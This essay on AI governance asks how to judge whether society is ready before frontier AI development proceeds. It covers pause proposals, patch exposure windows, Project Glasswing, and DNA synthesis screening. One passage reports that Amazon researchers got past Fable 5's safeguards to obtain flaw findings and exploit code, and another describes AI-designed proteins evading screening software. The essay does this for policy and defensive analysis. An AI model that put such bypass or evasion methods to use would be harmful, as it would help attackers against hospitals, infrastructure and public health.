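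In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the purpose as slowing down so that the world is ready. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the two countries would take the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe. They could reach that confidence before the world is ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that during the delay the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Preparing for superintelligence would compete for attention with these changes.

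In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which chipmakers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. As the old chips disappeared, secret training would become harder. Three of the researchers write in Mint that governments could sustain such a pause for a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient, but their article gives no condition for ending it. Restarting would also take time, because chipmakers would have to make training chips again.

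Other proposals ask for the ability to slow AI development before anyone settles the terms of a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter want the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. *The Closing Window* similarly aims for governments to be able to restrict development if they come to believe the risks are unacceptable. MIRI researchers call this ability an "off switch" and see it as a step towards an internationally coordinated halt.

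### Time to keep up

The AI companies' own proposals come closer to addressing society. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a pause so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. His three steps were independent evaluators inside companies, common standards among democracies, and eventually global agreements. These steps could slow AI down, but they would not by themselves prepare anyone outside the companies, and the extra time might go to other things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on his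 argument for a version of the pause in which companies move their compute from capability research to safety research. That would help them make safer models but leave outside defences as they were.

Amodei became more specific in a second essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model. Even 90 days would be too short to build most of these defences, and the wait would not restrict the model's release to the public.

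OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) lists progress in cyber defence as another reason to revise the limits. At least part of the condition therefore concerns the outside world, but the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Diario TI points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

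| Plan | What has to happen before the next step | Does it require a prepared society? |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | Members accept conditions proposed by a new organisation | Yes, but the tests do not exist yet |
| OpenAI's November essay | Developers show adequate safeguards, and the limits rise with safety and human capabilities | In part, without a stated level |
| The MIRI agreement | Probably a record of success in alignment and a consensus on its methods, with controls on misuse | Optional |
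| *AI 2040* | The two governments become confident in the safety of their systems | No, but it hopes the time will be used for this |
| Amodei's two essays | A waiting period ends without an extension | No, but they hope risk prevention will keep up |
| *How to pace the US frontier* | Auditors can enforce limits on companies, and later each company stays under a risk ceiling | No, though readiness could lower the estimated risk |
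| *Coordinated Pausing* | Adequate safety precautions are in place | No |
| The hardwired pause | No stated condition | No |
| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No stated terms, only a request for tools | No |

Some people want more resilience but don't make it a condition of permission for more powerful models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an expert strategy for Europe that includes resilience to AI crises among its five urgent objectives.

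### Four ways to write the rule

Even if the members agreed on what readiness means, they would still have to decide how it affects permission for the next step. They could set a hard minimum in every area, so that failure in any one blocks it. They could treat readiness as one factor among several and let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. They could set a fixed delay followed by a review. Or they could approve the next step by default unless someone shows a specific gap in society's defences.

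Suppose the states with the 10²⁶ FLOP cap reach their gate with these invented figures. Hospitals and power companies are counted together, and 85% of them install an urgent software fix within two weeks of its release. Makers of synthetic DNA screen 70% of their orders, and that share is rising four percentage points a month. Governments complete 90% of the steps in an emergency drill on time. The model and its developer score 95 out of 100 in safety tests.

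Under the hard minimum, the states require 90% for screening and 80% for everything else. Screening is below 90%, so the gate stays closed for five months, until screening reaches that level.

If readiness is one factor among several, the states might average the four figures and require 80. The average is 85, so the gate opens at once. Doubling the weight of screening lowers the average only to 82, which still passes. With equal weights, screening could fall to 50% and the average would still be 80. Averaging is dangerous when the areas protect against different threats, since fast software repair, for example, doesn't stop anyone from ordering the genes of a virus.

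With a fixed delay of three months, screening has risen to 82% of orders by the review. The rule sets only the date of the review, so the decision is up to the reviewers. If they approve, the gate opens with 18% of orders unscreened. If they extend the delay by another three months, the gate opens with 6% unscreened, a month later than under the hard minimum.

Under approval by default, anyone who wants to stop the next step has two months to show a gap that the new model would make more dangerous. A biosecurity agency points to the 30% of orders that nobody screens. If tests show that the model gives novices much more help with pathogens than existing models do, the next step is blocked until screening reaches 90%, which takes five months. If the model adds nothing in biology, the objection fails and the next step goes ahead after two months. The hard minimum would delay that same model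 for five months, even though it doesn't increase the biological risk.

The rules differ most when information is missing. Suppose the DNA makers stop reporting how many orders they screen.

| Rule | When the gate opens | If the DNA makers stop reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum in every area | Month 5 | It stays closed until they report |
| One factor among several | At once | It depends on the figure officials use instead |
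| Fixed delay, then review | Month 3 or 6 | The review takes place on the same date |
| Approval by default | Month 2 or 5 | It opens in month 2 unless somebody proves the gap another way |

Under a hard minimum, anyone who wants AI to stay limited can gain by withholding information. Under approval by default, the companies waiting for permission gain if nobody measures the defences. Whichever rule the states chose, they could reduce both problems by legally requiring the DNA makers to report and funding an agency to check the figures.

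The existing plans contain rough versions of these rules. Finke's conditions would have to cover three kinds of catastrophe, which suggests a minimum for each, although the new organisation could choose another method. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling applies to total risk, so readiness is one factor in it. Amodei's waiting period is a fixed delay that could be extended. He also wants regulators to be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That resembles approval by default, except that regulators would block a release because of a fault in the model, not in society's defences.

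A hard minimum protects best against a single weak area, provided it applies only to areas the model makes more dangerous. In the example, the states could drop the screening requirement for a model that doesn't increase biological risk. They would then rely more on tests of the model, and those tests might miss a dangerous skill.

### Can a temporary halt become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, objects that a temporary halt can become indefinite because people can always change the conditions for ending it. Once DNA makers screen 90% of orders, someone can ask for 99%, or point out that nobody has checked the water supply. Each demand may be reasonable, but no society is ever completely prepared, so those who want to keep the halt will always have a real gap to point to. People who would have benefited from a better model, such as patients waiting for a new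 medicine, may never know what they lost.

Some proposals do not specify exactly when a pause would end. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" but set no maximum, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The MIRI agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and its conditions remain open to debate. Anthropic's delay of the main training of its next model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. UA.News reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. People outside the company cannot tell in advance what would satisfy him.

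Competition limits how long one country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, and it expects that the United States could then speed up again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leading country pausing alone could wait at most 12.0 months before its rival overtakes it, or 11.9 if the later stages of AI development take twice as long. This only weakly supports the estimate, because the model also assumes that the rival needs 12 months to catch up. But if the estimate is roughly right, the risk of a halt becoming indefinite arises mainly under international agreements. Even those can end early, as when the United States withdrew in 2002 from an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences for an unlimited time.

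One reply to the objection is to fix the length of the halt. Finke's agreement would end after five years unless the members accepted new conditions or voted for two more years. Those who wanted to continue the halt would have to win agreement again, which is harder than blocking a decision to end it. The disadvantage is that companies would know the end date, and Finke expects them to use the time to prepare a larger effort if they were confident the limits would lapse. The AI Futures Project warns that compute could pile up during a long agreement and allow a very fast burst of progress once it ended. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce that danger.

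Another reply is to state the conditions in advance, so that the 90% requirement isn't raised after the DNA makers have met it. This also protects against pressure from companies that would profit from a lower standard. Finke's plan doesn't offer this protection in its first five years, because the conditions do not exist yet. Fixed conditions will also miss new dangers. If a model turns out to help with an attack nobody had thought of, the states should not have to ignore that because the attack wasn't on the list.

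A combined rule could handle most such cases. When the states open one gate, they would publish the conditions for the next. Any condition they added later would apply only to the gate after that one. In an emergency, they could impose a new condition sooner, but it would expire after six months unless they voted to renew it. In the example, they could not raise the screening requirement from 90% to 99% in the fourth month without declaring an emergency, but they could require 99% before the step to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A majority could still declare one emergency after another, but it would have to do so publicly every six months, and a state that considered the emergencies a pretext could cite that record when it withdrew.

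## How would one tell that cyber defences are ready?

In the example of the states with a cap, 85% of hospitals and power companies install an urgent software fix within two weeks, which is enough to pass. But two weeks is quick enough only if attackers need longer to exploit the flaw. If a new model lets them do it in two days, a hospital that takes the full two weeks is open to attack for twelve days. A test of cyber defences therefore has to compare how quickly defenders fix flaws with how quickly attackers can exploit them using the new model.

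### From a flaw to a repaired computer

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read patients' records without a password. Defenders deal with it in four steps. Someone finds the flaw and confirms that it is real. The program's maintainers write and publish a fix, or patch. Everyone who runs the program installs the patch. If an attacker gets in first, the victim has to shut them out and restore its systems.

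Finding flaws used to be the hard part of securing software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that AI has made this so much easier that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and repair what the models find. Across a whole society, installation is usually the slowest step, because programmers write a patch once but every operator has to install it. A hospital, for example, must work out which of its machines contain the flawed program, test that the patch doesn't break them, and find a time when it can switch them off.

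Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, as in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Software companies have long tried to limit this danger by keeping the details of a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. The delay gives users time to update, but it works less well when a model can find the flaw from the patch alone.

### The exposure window

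The time during which an operator is open to attack is

exposure window = time to install − time to a working attack,

with both times counted from the day the patch comes out. If the result is zero or less, the operator has installed the patch in time.

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and criminals take 25 days to turn it into an attack, which leaves a window of 5 days when the hospital can be attacked. If a new model cuts the criminals' work to 2 days, the window grows to 28 days, although nothing at the hospital has changed. To get back to 5 days, the hospital would have to install the patch within a week.

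Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the program's makers do. If they have a working attack 10 days before the patch comes out, the time to an attack is −10 days and the hospital's window is 40 days. Even a hospital that installed the patch the day it came out would have been exposed for 10 days. During that time, only other defences, such as splitting up its network and keeping offline backups, can help it.

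Operators also differ widely. The table adds up the exposure of 100 invented operators in operator-days, so ten operators exposed for three days each count as 30.

| Operators | Time to install | Exposure if an attack takes 25 days | Exposure if an attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 large | 7 days | 0 | 300 |
| 30 medium-sized | 30 days | 150 | 840 |
| 10 small | 180 days | 1,550 | 1,780 |
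| All 100 | | 1,700 | 2,920 |

These operators would meet a rule requiring 90% of them to install patches within 30 days. But with the new model, the ten operators that miss that deadline account for 61% of the exposure. Cutting the small operators' patching time from 180 days to 30 would reduce total exposure by 1,500 operator-days, compared with 240 from cutting the large operators' time from 7 days to 3.

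A useful measure would need to give a day of exposure at a power station more weight than one at a dentist's surgery. It would also have to allow for changes in whom criminals attack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that small organisations have been fairly safe from tailored attacks because such attacks take skilled labour, which criminals save for valuable targets. With AI agents, criminals can cheaply attack thousands of small targets and profit even if most attempts fail. A waterworks that has never been attacked may have escaped only because attacking it was not worth the effort until now.

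Testers can measure the attackers' side directly by giving a new model some freshly published patches and timing how long it takes to build working attacks. They can then calculate how quickly operators would have to install patches to limit the time their systems are exposed. This works for a gate before release, but at a gate before training the model doesn't exist yet, so the states would have to rely on a forecast.

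### Project Glasswing

The nearest real case of a company holding back a model for the sake of defenders is Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) considered the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but did not release the model to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) explained that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

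In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* gives the count for these programs in May (Coopersmith, 2026) and November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source programs | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
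|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched 532, or about one for every seven reports. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

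The true position could be somewhat better. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Some maintainers publish a patch without announcing it, and others have had the report for only a few weeks. But according to the dashboard, a published patch may not be widely installed. The dashboard also lists almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

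In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. The dashboard now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check whether the company changed it. This partly answers his complaint, but doesn't show how well other models would have done on the same programs.

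Organisations that control their own code have fixed flaws much faster than volunteer open-source maintainers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

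### What ended the restriction?

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. It said that a general release would require safeguards strong enough to block criminal use, and that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with such safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

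The public had therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Less than three weeks before the release, Anthropic estimated that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to them. Neither of its two progress reports set a number of flaws to be repaired, or any other standard for the world's defences, that had to be met before release. The wait gave defenders time, but the condition for release concerned Anthropic's own safeguards. If those safeguards hold, criminals cannot use the model's full abilities, so defenders still have extra time after the release. That time ends when somebody else offers a similar model without the safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

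OpenAI divided access in a similar way in September 2026. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The Critical level describes the model's capabilities and doesn't measure the state of defences, so Astra would still be classed as Critical if every hospital installed patches on the day they were released.

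### Why did the US government suspend Anthropic's models?

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government's reason was the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

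Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The two explanations are compatible, because a way around the safeguards matters more if a foreign army might use it, but the government has not published evidence showing how serious it thought the bypass was. Members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the order in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require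 them to.

Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on model releases, and disclose malicious use. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. These conditions all concern the model or its developer. For two weeks, the order even took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software, and Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban because it hampered such work.

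Another government policy did more for outside defences. An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. But the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the order expressly creates no power to license or approve models, so no release has to wait for the clearinghouse to make progress.

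### The network failures of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, large computer failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected an attack using AI, but so far nobody has published evidence of one.

The causes given for the first three are ordinary. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed an old software bug, extra traffic and a temporary shortage of servers, and found no sign of an attack or AI interference. The bug came from a patch Microsoft had installed in July, according to Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026). The bug had no effect until the other two problems occurred together, and then more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in less than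 two hours. In air traffic control, a contractor was replacing copper cables with optical fibre, and a new router in Arkansas flooded the network with data. Chase said the cause was a software fault in its own equipment.

Another claim is that AI contributed indirectly, by finding so many flaws that organisations rushed out patches and broke their own systems. Senator Mark Warner suggested this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence also blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems, but did not mention AI in that explanation. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) cites a newspaper report that bank executives and NSA officials told Congress much the same. Its headline goes further than the article, whose sources blame rushed updates. The explanation fits some of the facts, but the published accounts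 do not connect any particular failure to a flaw that AI had found. The air traffic failure began with new cables and a router, not a rushed patch.

Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thinks a common cause is very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft were all among Glasswing's first partners. Their shared membership is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic picked organisations whose software much of the world depends on, and failures at such organisations make the news.

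The failures still matter for readiness criteria, because they show that a change to a critical system can stop it as completely as an attack. Suppose a hospital installs 50 urgent patches a year and tests each one for a month, after which 1 in 500 still causes an outage. It can expect one outage every ten years. If it tests for only a few days so that it is exposed for less time, and 1 in 100 patches now causes an outage, it can expect one every two years. A criterion that rewards only speed would push hospitals towards shorter testing and more frequent outages.

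### What could inspectors measure?

Anthropic advises software makers to publish patches sooner and operators to test and install them faster. It also recommends basic protections that work even when a patch is late, such as a second login step, safer default settings and detailed logs. Each recommendation suggests something inspectors could measure, but Anthropic does not say what level would count as ready, so the pass marks in the table are invented.

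| What to measure | Example of a pass | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 90% have a patch within 90 days | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Installation of urgent patches at large critical operators | 95% within 7 days | Attackers who need less than 7 days |
| Installation at small critical operators | 90% within 14 days | Operators that no register lists |
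| Second login step, safer settings and logs | In use at 95% of operators | Protections that exist only on paper |
| Recovery in an unannounced drill | Essential services return within 24 hours | Stolen data, which no backup brings back |
| Updates that cause an outage | No more than 1 in 1,000 | Faults that appear months later, as at Microsoft |

Small operators are listed on a separate line because an average that included large operators could hide how the small ones are doing. Inspectors would check installation better by examining a random sample of machines than by asking managers, who may not know about every device they own.

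Recovery matters most when defenders cannot install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. If a model can turn a patch into an attack in two days, few hospitals will ever install patches that fast, and a gate that required it would stay closed. The states could instead accept a longer exposure window for hospitals that have shown in a drill that they can treat patients without their main network and restore it within a day. This would work against attackers who shut systems down, but much less well against those who steal medical records.

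Real failures can serve as unplanned drills. In November, air traffic stopped with about 3,500 aircraft in the air and began to move again after 4 hours and 45 minutes. All of the aircraft landed safely, because controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar. Microsoft's services took nearly a day to recover, but the British government said that critical services had kept running. These results are encouraging for accidental faults, but an attacker would probably have tried to disable the backups as well.

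A cheaper method is to ask people how ready they think their country is. The World Economic Forum surveyed 409 people in 57 countries about their confidence in national preparedness, but about seven people per country is too few to compare countries. Even a much larger survey would be weak evidence. A bank's head of security may know her own systems well, but she can't know how long the local waterworks takes to install a patch. Her confidence could rise after a quiet year even if nobody repaired anything, or fall because she tested her backups and found problems. People also disagree about events that everyone can see. After the November failures, President Trump told reporters "It's fine", while Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, called the situation "not fine". Inspectors can use surveys to choose where to look first, but survey results shouldn't determine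 whether a gate opens.

### Do defenders need the new model to get ready for it?

A readiness criterion may be impossible to meet if defenders can prepare for a stronger model only by using it. Without Mythos Preview, many of the flaws it found would still be there for an attacker with a similar model to find. Zhuo and colleagues argue more generally that defenders can predict attacks by AI agents only if they have AI agents that can attack, and that limits on access fail once models with this ability spread.

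Giving defenders the model first solves the problem for a gate before release, but not for a gate before training, because defenders cannot use a model that nobody has trained. With a gate before release, developers would train the model, trusted defenders would use it to find and fix flaws, and the public would get it once the defences were ready. Zhuo and colleagues suggest something similar for agents built to attack. These agents would work only inside closed and audited test networks, and their findings would then go into purely defensive tools.

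The objection is also weaker for the slow parts of the job, since defenders don't need Mythos Preview to install last month's patches, switch on a second login step or test their backups. Models that are already public can also find many flaws, as the 2,100 repairs made with Opus 4.7 suggest. Mythos Preview is most useful for finding flaws that weaker models miss and for writing patches, which many Glasswing partners now use it to do.

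Glasswing also shows the limits of early access. It reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Its benefits extend beyond the participants, because a repair by Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux protects everyone who installs it. But the many customers who install late are at greater risk until they do, because attackers can study each new patch to find the flaw it fixes. A programme that produces thousands of patches in a few months therefore exposes slow operators thousands of times. Software makers can reduce this exposure by combining many repairs into one update, though some flaws then stay open a little longer.

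Each additional partner is another place where someone might steal or misuse the model. Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards, which is easier for well-equipped companies than for a small waterworks, so the defenders who most need help may be the last to get it. A government can also withdraw access at any time, as the US government did in June.

Suppose Anthropic had promised at the start to wait until 90% of the open-source flaws reported to maintainers had a patch. Reports came in about seven times as fast as patches, so the backlog would have grown while it waited. A better measure would use a fixed list, such as the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if every patch on the November dashboard had been for a flaw on that list, only 39% would have had one by 2 November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began. By then, based on AISI's estimate of the lag, open-weight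 models might have caught up with Mythos Preview. Waiting longer for overworked volunteers would have done little good. Paying more people to write and install patches would have shortened the wait, and Anthropic has begun to support a programme that helps open-source maintainers deal with bug reports.

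## How would one tell that biological defences are ready?

Testers can give a new model a software patch and measure how long the model takes to build an attack. They can't do the same in biology, because making a real pathogen to test whether a model helps would be dangerous and might break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and that developers sometimes withhold the results.

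The evidence on how much AI helps attackers is thin and mixed. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. In one trial, a model without safeguards gave people substantial help with proxy tasks, but earlier trials found little or no effect. A randomised trial published in 2026 found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete a series of laboratory tasks, though newer models may help more.

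States at a gate cannot calculate an exposure window from such results, but they can examine the defences. Screening makes it harder to get the material for a pathogen. If someone releases one anyway, early detection reveals the outbreak, masks and clean air slow it, and vaccines and treatments protect people until it ends.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order genes from companies that make DNA, and synthesis screening is the check these companies run on orders and customers. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, while the company checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Staff investigate anything that looks wrong before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening can stop someone who has no infectious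 sample from making a pathogen from ordered DNA, but it does not protect against natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents.

Screening software works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one in its database. AI tools for designing proteins can produce versions that look different but might still do the same harm. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the software would recognise them. Researchers from Microsoft and partner organisations used freely available AI tools to generate altered versions of harmful proteins, then ran these through the software that DNA makers use.

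Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that researchers generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins. Biosecurity software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the altered ones. After an update, it missed about 3%. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the study, reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that the update greatly improved detection of the altered proteins that were more likely to work like the originals.

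The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. The 3% also applies only to the design tools in the study. Later tools might produce proteins that the updated software misses, so a pass in 2025 does not guarantee a pass at a gate in 2027. But the study shows that a software update can fix a weakness in this layer, and states could require a similar test before each gate.

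Recognising an altered version of a known danger is easier than recognising a new one. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting future dangerous proteins a significant challenge. Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that no filter can do this reliably and that money should go to testing, manufacturing and emergency response. In their experiment, programs that predict whether proteins bind to each other missed many known cases. Those programs differ from the software in the Microsoft study, so the result doesn't show that screening fails against known threats.

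James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News. That is reassuring, but it means inspectors can't judge screening by the number of criminals it catches. A company that has caught nobody may have had no criminal customers, or it may have missed one. Inspectors would have to place their own test orders.

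### Who has to screen?

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening back to voluntary government guidance in 2010. An April 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the government's health emergency agency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether they had.

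The US government published its new policy on 5 November 2026, 549 days after the order. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report on the policy, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identity and screen orders. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from October 2027.

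The policy doesn't cover researchers without federal money, or machines that laboratories already own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must put much of it into practice, but may not get enough money to do so. It is also somewhat unclear what the software should look for. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported in early October that a US standard would soon require DNA makers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble any listed sequence. The government had not yet issued the promised guidance on how to do this.

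NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the new system workable and asks Congress to extend it to everyone. A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Some of the industry also wants screening to be required. Writing from a DNA synthesis company, Gammack argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may take customers from those that screen.

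The British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with mandatory biosecurity checks, but the Act needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the US market, even without a treaty.

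These gaps show why the share of screened orders is a poor measure of readiness. In the example of the states with a cap, the biological condition was that DNA makers screen 90% of orders. If their software catches 97% of dangerous orders, someone who picks a supplier at random has about an 87% chance of being caught, but someone who finds a supplier that doesn't screen has no chance. A better condition would require the law in every member state to cover all suppliers and customers, and each supplier to pass unannounced tests.

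### Finding an outbreak early

Early detection gives the other defences more time, although it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a pathogen. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks earlier leaves officials with one-sixteenth as many new cases when they start to act. They can then trace contacts and isolate infected people while there are still few enough to find.

Doctors may notice an unusual group of patients, or laboratories may find a pathogen in samples from clinics or sewage. Much of this work tests for particular pathogens, so it can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. A city could start collecting sewage samples within months. A national network would probably take years, because it needs laboratories, trained staff and officials with the authority to act on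 a warning.

Bengio and colleagues describe wider disease monitoring, which could better detect new threats and deliberate attacks, as a complement to screening. They list detection networks among the existing measures that could help against AI-enabled attacks, but give no figure for how much of the world these networks cover. Peer reviews called Joint External Evaluations already assess countries' ability to detect threats, but a drill would show more directly how fast the system works.

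One existing standard is 7-1-7, a public health target under which a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authorities within 1 day, and complete the first steps of its response within 7 more days. Inspectors could test detection and notification by sending a laboratory a harmless but unfamiliar sample without warning and timing how long the report takes to reach the right official.

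### Masks and clean air

Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air, protect the people who have to keep working during an outbreak. If nurses, power station staff and lorry drivers all stay at home, the loss of services could kill people who never catch the disease.

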